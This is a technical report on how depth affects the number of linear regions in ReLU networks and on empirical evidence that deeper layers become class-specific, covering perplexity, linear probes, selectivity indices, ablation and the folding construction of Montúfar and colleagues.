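# Linear regions and depth in ReLU networks: what the results of Montúfar, Raghu and Eldan say about abstraction in deeper layers

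## Linear regions, activation patterns and the claim about deeper layers

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers of small computing units, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), this became the most common kind of unit partly because it gave competitive results in experiments in 2010 and 2011.

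A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and computes one linear function on each. Much of the theory concerns what such a network gains from having more layers, and three papers are standard references: *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* by Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* by Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), and *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* by Eldan and Shamir (2015). Other researchers have since cited them to support the claim that deeper layers become more abstract and more specific to the classes a network learns to tell apart. Whether the mathematics supports that claim depends a good deal on what "abstract" and "specific" mean.

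### From one unit to a piecewise linear function

An input is a list x of d numbers. For a grey-scale image, d is the number of pixels. A ReLU unit has d weights w and a bias b; it computes z = w·x + b and outputs max(0, z). The unit is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. A hidden layer is a set of n such units that all receive the same inputs. The network has L hidden layers in a row, with N units in total, followed by an output layer that only takes weighted sums. In a classifier, the output layer produces one number per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. Depth means L.

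Now take one input and note which units are active. An active unit passes z on unchanged and an inactive unit passes on zero. As long as no unit switches, the network does nothing except take weighted sums of weighted sums, and those are again weighted sums. For two hidden layers the whole computation is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's hold the weights, the b's hold the biases, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. With D₁ and D₂ fixed, the expression multiplies out to Tx + t for a single matrix T and a single vector t. (Strictly this is an affine function, because of the constant t, but the literature says "linear".) Other active units mean other D's, and in general another T and t. The pieces join without a jump, since a unit's output is zero at the moment it switches. Take away the switching, and a network of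 any depth collapses into one linear function.

### How many regions one layer makes

A unit in the first layer switches where w·x + b = 0. In the plane that equation describes a line, in three dimensions a plane, and in d dimensions a flat set of dimension d − 1, a hyperplane. A layer of n units therefore draws n hyperplanes through the input space, and the question of how many regions it makes is an old one in geometry. Zaslavsky settled it in 1975, and Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, applied the answer to ReLU layers. The number of regions is at most

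C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Hyperplanes in "general position" reach this maximum. In the plane, general position means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in one point, and random weights satisfy it almost surely.

Four lines in the plane give at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. Pascanu and colleagues prove the plane case by adding one line at a time. The empty plane is one region, and the first line splits it in two. The second line crosses the first at one point, which divides the new line into two pieces. Each piece splits one existing region, so the total rises to 4. The third line has two crossing points and three pieces, which brings the total to 7, and the fourth has four pieces, which brings it to 11. Four parallel lines make only 5 regions, and four lines through a common point make 8. Raghu and colleagues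 use the same step in higher dimensions. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces and each piece splits one region, so the maximum number of regions for n hyperplanes in d dimensions, r(n, d), equals r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

Four units have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive, but in the plane at least five of them never occur. Combinations are ruled out in this way only when there are more units than input dimensions. For n ≤ d the sum equals 2ⁿ, and a first layer of 100 units on images of 784 pixels can realise every combination somewhere in its input space, though perhaps not on actual images. When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!, which grows only as a power of n. Pascanu and colleagues compare deep and shallow networks in this setting, with d fixed.

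### Boundaries that bend

The weighted sum z of a second-layer unit is linear in the first layer's outputs, which are only piecewise linear in x. Inside any one region of the first layer, the equation z = 0 describes a flat boundary. Where that boundary crosses into the next region, a first-layer unit switches on or off, the coefficients of x in z change, and the boundary bends.

For example, a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂ can have the four first-layer units max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), which Pascanu and colleagues also use as an example. Their boundaries are the two coordinate axes. A second-layer unit that gives each of them the weight −1 and has bias 1 has z = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. In the upper right quadrant, z is 1 − x₁ − x₂, so the unit's boundary lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. In the upper left quadrant, z is 1 + x₁ − x₂, so the boundary turns through a right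 angle where it crosses the vertical axis. It does the same at the other three half-axes and forms a diamond around the origin, inside which the unit is active. A single first-layer unit can't enclose an area like this because its boundary is a straight line.

Raghu and colleagues drew the boundaries for a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of four units each. The four first-layer boundaries are straight lines. The second-layer boundaries bend where they cross those lines, and the third-layer boundaries bend where they cross the boundaries of either earlier layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes".

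Later layers cannot cut every region equally well, though. Huchette and colleagues point out that where only one first-layer unit is active, the second layer receives a single varying number. All second-layer boundaries in that region are therefore parallel, so two units can split it into at most three pieces instead of four. Where no first-layer unit is active, the second layer receives a constant and cannot cut the region.

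### Patterns and regions

Papers use the following four terms differently, so this report defines them here. The layer pattern of an input is the list of which units in one layer are active for it. The activation pattern is the same list for the whole network. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. A set of linear inequalities defines this region, so it is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function. Two networks that compute the same function therefore have the same linear regions, but they can have different activation regions if they compute it in different ways.

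The diamond network has more activation regions than linear regions. If its output is the second-layer unit itself, the graph of the function is a four-sided pyramid standing on a flat plain. The axes and the diamond cut the input plane into eight activation regions, four inside the diamond and four outside, but there are only five linear regions: the four faces of the pyramid and the plain. Outside the diamond the second layer is at zero, so the differences between the four first-layer patterns do not affect the output. The plain has a hole where the diamond is, so it is not convex.

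Hanin and Rolnick describe two ways in which several activation regions can form a single linear region. In the first, the ReLUs zero out an entire layer, which merges many activation regions into one linear region. In the second, the weights happen to make the changes in slope cancel. For example, both ReLUs in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) switch at zero, but the sum equals x everywhere, so both sides belong to one linear region. Linear regions never outnumber activation regions, and Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

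The number of regions depends on how they are defined. Under a strict definition, the diamond network has 17 activation regions, because the origin and the points exactly on the axes have their own patterns. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent. One of their example networks, with two inputs and six hidden units, has from 3 to 7 linear regions depending on the definition. Huchette and colleagues, for instance, use "linear region" for what this report calls an activation region. The theorems are still compatible, because an upper limit on activation regions is also an upper limit on linear regions.

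### The claim about deeper layers

In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), Davel, Theunissen and colleagues trained ReLU classifiers on small images. They found that units in the first layers were active for some samples of several classes, while a unit deeper in the network was active for practically all samples of a class or for none. Before analysing this, they cite Montúfar, Raghu, and Eldan and Shamir together for the earlier observations that the units of later layers create "many additional distinct linear regions" and that "with depth, layer behavior becomes more abstract and class-specific".

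The first statement is about geometry, and one can check it on an untrained network, whereas the second is about what layers do with labeled samples.

The second idea is also the older one. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (2011) states that the deeper levels of a network often capture more abstract features, such as parts of objects, and that these features generally change less under transformations such as a geometric change to the image. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list more abstract features in higher layers as one of two advantages of deep networks, and explain "more abstract" as "more removed from the data". They write that depth "can potentially" lead to such features. Pascanu and colleagues open their paper on counting regions with the same hope, that the first layer will detect edges and later layers will detect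 parts of objects and then whole objects.

The most likely source for "abstract" among the three papers that Davel and colleagues cite is an appendix by Montúfar and colleagues. They trained a network with three hidden layers on photographs of faces and compared the linear functions that single units compute for different inputs. They concluded that a hidden unit "learns to be invariant to more abstract and interesting translations ...". For one unit in the third layer, they constructed three different inputs that all produce an output of exactly 2.5 and all show a wide-open mouth and open eyes. This suggests abstraction, but the evidence is weak. Above the first layer, they drew twenty units per layer at random, displayed the four whose linear functions differed most, and judged the pictures by eye. The network was trained to sort the faces into seven expressions, but they do not report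 which expressions a hidden unit was active for.

It does point to a testable meaning of "abstract", in which a layer is more abstract the more different inputs it treats alike. In the strict sense, two inputs are alike if they produce the same outputs at that layer, so every later layer must also give the same result for both. In the loose sense, they only need to share a layer pattern, which is easier to count on real samples. The second layer of the diamond network gives the same output for (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.3), and all points inside the diamond share a layer pattern although their outputs vary.

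"Class-specific" adds the condition that inputs a layer treats alike also share a label. A single unit is class-specific if it is active for nearly all samples of some classes and nearly none of the others. A layer that gives every sample its own pattern meets the condition trivially, so the condition is informative only for layers that are already abstract to some degree. If the label of a point records whether x₁ is positive, the second layer of the diamond network is abstract but useless, because it treats (0.2, 0.3) and (−0.2, 0.3) alike although they belong to different classes, and no later layer can separate them again. If the label instead records whether the point lies inside the diamond, the same unit with the same weights is perfectly class-specific. The regions are identical in both cases, so counting them cannot distinguish the two.

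Montúfar and colleagues choose the weights of a deep network by hand so that it has a very large number of linear regions. Raghu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of activation patterns that holds for every choice of weights, and they also study networks with random weights. Eldan and Shamir prove a theorem about how closely a network with one hidden layer can approximate a function computed by a small network with two hidden layers. (They call these "2-layer" and "3-layer" networks because they also count the output layer.) They do not count regions, and they remark that region counts do not translate directly into a lower bound on the approximation error.

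## How hidden units become class-specific with depth

The theorems of Montúfar, Raghu, and Eldan and Shamir do not involve labels, so the evidence for class-specific units has to come from trained networks. The most direct evidence comes from Davel and colleagues, who trained fully connected ReLU networks, in which each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer. They used two standard sets of small grey-scale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Both have ten classes and roughly 1,000 test images per class.

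Davel and colleagues deliberately kept the set-up simple, using a squared-error loss and no data augmentation, dropout or batch normalisation. One series of networks had up to 10 hidden layers of 100 units each, and another had 10 hidden layers of 20 to 200 units each. They trained the networks from three random starts and kept the versions with the lowest validation error. Test error fell over the first few added layers, then levelled off, and did not rise even with 20 hidden layers.

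### Which classes activate which units

For every unit, Davel and colleagues computed the percentage of each class's samples that activate it. They plotted these percentages for an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 100 units, once with random starting weights and once after training. The units run from input to output along the horizontal axis, and each has one coloured point per digit.

In the trained network, most units in the first two hidden layers respond to a mixture of digits, and the all-or-none units are in later layers. Davel and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks of various shapes, trained with different algorithms on different tasks, as long as the network had enough layers and units.

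They had expected from the earlier complexity results that the change would spread over the available depth, but they found it "strikingly sharp". Region counts give no reason to expect such a change at any particular depth.

### Layer perplexity

To put a number on the transition, Davel and colleagues turned to whole layers. For each class and each layer, they listed the layer patterns that the test samples of the class produce. If pᵢ is the share of the samples with the i-th pattern, the entropy and the layer perplexity are

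H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  and  P = exp(H)

For a class of 1,000 samples, P is 1 if all of them share one pattern, 2 if they divide equally between two patterns, and 1,000 if every sample has its own. Rare patterns add little to P. If 900 samples share one pattern and each of the other 100 has its own, the layer uses 101 patterns, but P is about 2.2.

Averaged over the ten classes, perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers, or nearly one pattern per test image. It was very near 1 in the late layers of sufficiently wide and deep networks. The drop was steeper in wider networks and more gradual on Fashion-MNIST, where the networks also made more errors. Once width and depth exceeded a task-dependent threshold, network size hardly affected where the drop occurred. A ten-layer network therefore completes the transition early, and its remaining layers only pass on a code for the class, with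 a different code in each layer.

Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers as well. A shortage of possible patterns can't explain this, because even 20 units allow 2²⁰, about a million. Since the wider networks also had lower test error, Davel and colleagues suspect that keeping samples apart in the early layers helps a network generalise.

Some of the sharpness may come from using perplexity as the measure. With 1,000 test samples, a class's perplexity cannot exceed 1,000. It would be above 900 whether a layer spread the class evenly over ten thousand patterns or over a million, so a large decline within the first layers could go unnoticed. Perplexity also counts two patterns as different if they differ in a single unit. If each of 100 units is independently in its usual state for 99% of a class's samples, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the samples, about 37%, show the usual pattern,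 and perplexity is far above 1 although every unit is almost perfectly consistent. The plot of single units has neither problem, however, and Davel and colleagues had already noted the sharpness there.

Low perplexity also doesn't prove by itself that a layer is class-specific. If all ten classes produce the same pattern in a layer, every class has a perplexity of 1, but the pattern can't be used to tell the classes apart. Davel and colleagues describe layers with a perplexity near 1 as fully class-specific, which is only right if different classes have different patterns, and a second experiment shows that they do.

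### Classifying from a single layer

In this experiment, Davel and colleagues treated every unit as a small classifier. A unit computes a weighted sum z for a new sample, and they estimated how likely that z would be for each class, in three ways:

- **The discrete classifier** uses only whether the unit is active. If 95% of the sandals in the training set and 10% of the coats activate a unit, an active unit counts 0.95 for "sandal" and 0.10 for "coat", and an inactive one counts 0.05 and 0.90.
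- **The continuous classifier** uses the value of z and compares it with a smoothed distribution of the training values for each class.
- **The combined classifier** uses the discrete estimate when the unit is inactive and the continuous one when it is active.

They then applied Bayes' rule to turn each estimate into a probability for every class, and multiplied each class's probabilities across all units in the layer, treating the units as independent. The class with the largest product is the layer's prediction. The accuracy of these predictions measures how much class information the layer's units provide, although the network itself never performs this calculation.

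In a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 units, the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two in the first layer. The difference shrank with depth, and in the later layers all three were almost equally accurate, matching or slightly exceeding the network itself. So in those layers, knowing which units are active is enough to classify inputs as accurately as the network does. This would be impossible if the classes shared an activation pattern, a possibility that the perplexity argument did not rule out.

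The three classifiers converged in accuracy at an earlier layer on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, and had trouble converging at all in networks with too few layers. Low width hurt the discrete classifier most. During training, accuracy rose much more in the later layers than in the early ones, where some units were active for many samples and others for only one or two. Davel and colleagues attribute these results to the weight updates, in which a unit learns only from the samples that activate it.

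They also tried sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and counted a unit as "on" when its output exceeded 0.5. In a Fashion-MNIST network with seven hidden layers, the discrete classifier again worked well, although the continuous one kept a small lead in the deeper layers. A sigmoid network is curved everywhere and has no linear regions, so on/off patterns can evidently carry class information without the regions counted in the theorems.

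Anything that added noise to training weakened the effect, but the overall trend remained. Batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values using the statistics of a small batch of samples), noise in the training data, and optimisers that don't adapt their step sizes generally raised layer perplexity and left fewer units in an all-or-none state.

*ReLU Code Space* (2020) examines on/off patterns in two networks trained on MNIST with different goals. In VGG16, a convolutional classifier, later layers separated the digits better than earlier ones. In an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, the patterns of different digits were hard to separate in the higher layers. Adding layers is therefore not enough to make patterns class-specific.

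### Linear probes

Other researchers measured the trend without looking at on/off patterns. The most common tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) described in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe is a linear classifier fitted to predict the labels from the outputs of a single layer in a trained network, without changing the network. A layer depends on the input only through the layers before it, so it can't contain more information about the label than they do. If the probe's error falls with depth, the information has therefore become easier for a linear classifier to use.

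Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.88 after the third block of layers, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. This decline is steady, unlike the abrupt one in Davel's networks. Part of it could come from the probes, because the number of features they receive grows from 256 to 2,048. But the number of features stays at 1,024 from the eighth block to the thirteenth, and the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51.

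Some of the improvement with depth occurs without training. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random, and the first ReLU reduced it the most.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports probes on a 152-layer ResNet. Accuracy on 300 separate classes peaked only at the very end of the network, while accuracy on the coarse division into animals and objects stopped rising around layer 124. The depth at which layers become class-specific thus depends on how fine the classes are, which fits the earlier drop that Davel and colleagues found on the easier of their two tasks. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), probes on the last two of ResNet-50's four stages had almost the same accuracy. A vision transformer in the same paper behaved differently during training.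 Separability kept rising in its later parts, but in its early parts it rose at first and then gradually declined.

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two camps. One wants the simplest possible probe, so that success reflects the layer and not the probe, and the other wants the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the layer. Even a linear probe, though, can overstate how specialised a layer is. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six labelled text datasets on a 28-layer model, and a linear classifier separated the training data perfectly in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer. When a layer has many more units than the probe has training samples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, so perfect separation of the training data is not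 evidence of specialisation. Accuracy on new samples is a better guide, and this is what Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 figures measure.

### Class selectivity and concept detectors

A probe uses a whole layer at once. To describe single units, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

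Here a is the unit's mean output for the class that drives it most, and b is its mean output over all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In studies of convolutional networks, a "unit" is usually a feature map, the output of one filter at all positions of the image, and researchers average its values over those positions. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth in an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and in a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

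The index and Davel's plot measure different things. A unit that outputs 1 for every sample of five classes and 0 for every sample of the other five is perfectly class-specific, but its selectivity is only 0.38. The two measures give consistent results for batch normalisation, though. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowered the selectivity of feature maps and increased the information each map carried about the classes, since more maps responded to several classes.

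A third approach is to identify the visual concept a unit responds to, whether or not that concept is a class. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that more units responded to simple elements and colours in early layers, and more to objects and scenes in late ones. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the comparison. They took the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations, marked where in the images these occurred, and measured the overlap with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "red" or "lamp". In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the fifth.

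They also showed how much such results depend on looking at single units. They randomly rotated the 256 outputs of a layer, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all of them. The layer remained exactly as useful for classification, since a later layer can undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer had units for 51 object classes, more than any earlier layer. One unit located aeroplanes, although aeroplanes were not among the training labels. Such a unit is abstract in the everyday sense and useful for several scene classes, including airfields and hangars, but not specific to one. Davel's measure and the concept labels can therefore give different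 results for the same unit.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, extended the comparison to four vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that can all exchange information from the first layer on. They labelled each unit with whichever of 20,000 English words best matched the images that activate it most. Colour words were the main category in the first layer, but by the last layer words for objects, animals and plants had almost entirely replaced them. In the first layer of one model, 19 units had the label "green", whereas in late layers a word usually occurred only once or twice. The labels in a ResNet-50 changed in the same general order.

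Only one of the four transformers had learned from class labels, so the trend towards objects doesn't require them. However, the model that had learned by filling in missing parts of images had the fewest concepts, and almost half of its middle-layer units were for textures and materials. The concepts in a network also depend on the distinctions it has to make. After Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers to recognise types of blood cell, units for colours and textures became more common and units for objects and natural things less common.

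Most of this work on concepts looks only at a unit's highest activations, a weakness that La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They found that other activation ranges also matter to the network's decisions and lead to different labels. A unit whose top 0.5% of activations fit one label may still respond weakly to much else.

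### What happens without the selective units

A unit may respond to one class without the network relying on it. To test whether the network relies on a unit, researchers "ablate" it, usually by fixing its output at zero, and measure accuracy again. Morcos and colleagues ablated one unit at a time and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a fully connected MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to reduce accuracy less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Removing units from early layers also reduced accuracy more than removing them from later ones, which Morcos and colleagues link to the theoretical work of Raghu and colleagues.

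Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. The more selective the removed unit was, the more accuracy fell on the worst-affected class.

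The largest of 365 changes will look big partly by chance. But removing the ten most important units for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40% on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Bau and colleagues later guarded against chance by choosing the units on training images and testing on others. When they removed 20 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. They repeated this for all 365 classes, and accuracy on the class whose units were removed averaged 53.0%. When they instead kept only the 20 most important units for a class and removed the other 492, accuracy on that class fell by only 3.6% on average.

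The two sets of results are compatible, and *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still cites both. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found a mixture, with some units important to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

Ablation can't show that a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes a unit only after the network has learned with it, and it can miss a property that several units share. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore added the average selectivity of all units to the training objective, with a weight that could reward or penalise it.

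In an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and got worse below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest reward reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

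The network might have moved its selectivity from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. This exception makes sense because an output layer that takes only weighted sums needs the classes in a form that weighted sums can separate, even if no single unit is class-selective.

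These results don't contradict Davel's, partly because the networks behave differently. Even when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity, most feature maps were active for at least 80% of the inputs. A feature map covers many positions, so it has many chances to be active. In such networks, the strength of a unit's response can distinguish classes even when the unit is active for all of them.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) combines ablation with training penalties to study a ResNet-50 as it trains on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and middle parts but stayed high in the last part. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, except in the last part, where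 it did more, so the network depends on selective units at least there.

Penalizing selectivity in the early and middle parts of the network from the start of training clearly lowered the final accuracy, but applying the same penalty from the fifth epoch on made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in those parts of a trained network are mostly left over from an earlier phase of training, when they were useful.

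### Beyond small image classifiers

Davel's perplexity measurements cover fully connected networks on two sets of small images. The closest match to their plot at a larger scale is a table in an earlier paper, *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015), which shows how often each of 1,000 classes activates each of 4,096 on/off units. Some units were on for every image of certain classes and off for every image of others. Because only some units behaved this way and the table does not compare layers, it supports the existence of class-specific units but not the sharp transition.

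Research on large image networks supports the broader shift from simple features to classes. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, observe that early layers in many large modern networks identify basic features and do not classify. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, found that deeper layers of vision transformers respond less selectively to edge orientation and more broadly to meaning. The layers where orientation selectivity peaked depended more on training method than on model size. However, the separation by depth is incomplete. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), images of the same class tended to share their most influential units at most layers, not only the last ones.

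Ablation gives similar results for sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identifies class-specific units in a general-purpose audio model. Switching off 26 units shared by "classical" and "jazz" affected recognition of those genres, while switching off random units had no impact.

Language models are a harder case because they learn to predict text and have no fixed list of classes. The units that matter most need not be those that respond to one category. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies 2,672 units in a small language model that have close counterparts in a second model. Removing them harmed text prediction far more than removing the same number of other units from the same layers. Units that do respond to a particular concept do not always become more common with depth. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), the units of Llama 3 that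 respond most selectively to personality traits cluster in layers 6 to 11 and again in layers 16 to 19. Those for agreeableness are already common in the earliest layers.

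## Montúfar and colleagues: how folding multiplies linear regions

A deep network can have more linear regions than a shallow one because its later layers can make the same cuts in many places at once. Pascanu and colleagues proved a first version of this in 2013. The same group, joined by Kyunghyun Cho, improved it a year later in the paper by Montúfar and colleagues. They chose the weights by hand in both papers, so the theorems are about the most regions a network of a given shape can have.

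### Copying cuts into several regions

Suppose the first hidden layer has n units and the input has d dimensions, and let p be n/d rounded down. Pascanu and colleagues place the n boundaries so that there are p regions with exactly d active units each, and no unit is active in more than one of them. Inside such a region, the d active units output d independent weighted sums, so the layer's output determines the input. Because the second layer has a separate weight for every first-layer unit, it can stretch each region separately until all p of them cover the same ball.

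Any cut the second layer makes through this ball appears in all p regions of the input space. With n units, the second layer can cut the ball into r(n, d) pieces, the maximum from the first section. So two hidden layers of n units give at least p · r(n, d) linear regions, and each additional layer multiplies this number by p again. Pascanu and colleagues compare this to a logical "or", since the later layers respond in the same way whether the input lies in one region or another.

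Ten first-layer units can cut the plane into 56 regions, though, and only five of those receive a copy of the second layer's cuts. The 2013 paper has a better method for layers of exactly 2d units. With two inputs, it uses the four first-layer units of the diamond network. Adding max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) gives |x₁|, and adding the other two gives |x₂|. A second layer that uses only these two sums treats all four quadrants alike, so it makes four copies of its cuts instead of two. This is like folding a sheet of paper along both axes and cutting through all four layers.

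### The zigzag

Montúfar and colleagues extended the folding to layers of any width. With one input x between 0 and 1 and three units, the recipe is

h(x) = max(0, 3x) − max(0, 6x − 2) + max(0, 6x − 4)

Up to x = 1/3, only the first unit is active, and h rises from 0 to 1. At x = 1/3 the second unit switches on and subtracts twice the first unit's slope, so h falls back to 0 at x = 2/3. Then the third unit switches on and h rises to 1 again. On each third of the interval, h takes every value from 0 to 1, and the inputs 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 all give 0.5.

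With p units, the first computes max(0, px) and the k-th computes max(0, 2px − 2(k − 1)), and their outputs enter the sum with alternating signs. These explicit formulas come from Nakahara, Kobayashi and Matsushima (2025), in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions*, who wrote out the weights of every layer because the 2014 paper mostly describes the procedure. (A reader who checks the original should use its appendix. The units printed in the main text switch at 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on, which does not produce the intervals that follow.)

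The second layer takes weighted sums of the first layer's outputs, so its weights can include the alternating signs. Each second-layer unit then works as if h were its input, even though no unit outputs h itself.

For d inputs, the construction splits the n units into d groups of p and ignores any left over. Each group computes a zigzag function of one coordinate. With d = 2 and p = 3, this divides the unit square into nine small squares and maps each onto the whole square. In d dimensions there are pᵈ small cubes, and whatever the second layer does to the unit cube happens in each of them. If the second layer also folds, each small cube is divided into pᵈ smaller ones, and so on through the first L − 1 layers.

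The last hidden layer, which does not need to fold, cuts the unit cube with hyperplanes in general position. One can always shrink and shift these hyperplanes until all their regions meet the cube. Neighbouring copies of this pattern are mirror images, so the slope changes at the fold and the copies count as separate linear regions, unless the function happens to be flat there.

With d = 2 and two folding layers of four units each, the point (0.1, 0.3) maps to (0.2, 0.6) and then to (0.4, 0.8). Fifteen other points in the square also map to (0.4, 0.8), including (0.9, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.2).

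### How many regions this gives

Theorem 4 of Montúfar and colleagues covers hidden layers of different widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least d. It states that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

(∏ floor(nᵢ/d)ᵈ) × (C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, d))

where the product runs over the layers i = 1 to L − 1 and "floor" means rounding down. The first factor is the number of cubes and the second is the number of pieces that the last layer cuts out of each.

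With two inputs and four units per layer, each folding layer contributes a factor of 4 and the last layer contributes a factor of 11. The table compares this with the older method of copying into p regions, and with a single layer with the same total number of units.

| Hidden layers of 4 units | Total units | One layer, exact maximum | Copying, at least | Folding, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
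| 2 | 8 | 37 | 22 | 44 |
| 3 | 12 | 79 | 44 | 176 |
| 6 | 24 | 301 | 352 | 11,264 |

The general theorem of 2013 shows an advantage for depth here only with six or more layers. However, the figures 44 and 176 were already in the 2013 paper, derived by the absolute-value method for width 2d. The later theorem improves most on the 2013 results when layers are wider. For example, with three layers of ten units and two inputs, copying gives 5² × 56 = 1,400 regions and folding gives 25² × 56 = 35,000, while a single layer of 30 units has at most 466.

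If d stays fixed and all layers have n units, the theorem implies growth of at least the order of (n/d)^((L−1)d) · nᵈ, which is exponential in the number of layers. A single layer with the same Ln units only reaches the order of Lᵈnᵈ. (The base n/d is an ordinary fraction. Some stored copies of the paper show it as the binomial coefficient "n choose d", and that cannot be right, because for two or more inputs the result would exceed the upper bound that Raghu and colleagues later proved.)

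Comparing networks with the same number of units slightly favors the deep one, because a unit in a later layer has n incoming weights instead of d. A deep network has on the order of Ln² parameters, while a single layer of Ln units has on the order of Ln. Both papers therefore also give the number of regions per parameter. With folding, the deep network has at least on the order of ((n/d)^((L−1)d) · n^(d−2))/L regions per parameter, and the shallow one has at most on the order of L^(d−1)n^(d−1). The six-layer network in the table has 117 weights and biases if it has one output. A one-layer network with 117 parameters has 29 hidden units and at most 436 linear regions, so the deep network keeps most of its advantage.

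The advantage of depth disappears when the input has many dimensions. If n is at least d but less than 2d, n/d rounds down to 1 and the layer no longer multiplies the number of regions. The networks of Davel and colleagues had 784 inputs and at most 200 units per layer, so they don't meet the theorem's condition that n be at least d. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018) proved in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that when d is at least as large as the total number of units, one wide layer can have strictly more linear regions than the same units split into several equal layers. One layer of 200 units on these images can therefore have more regions than ten layers of 20, one of the shapes that Davel and colleagues trained.

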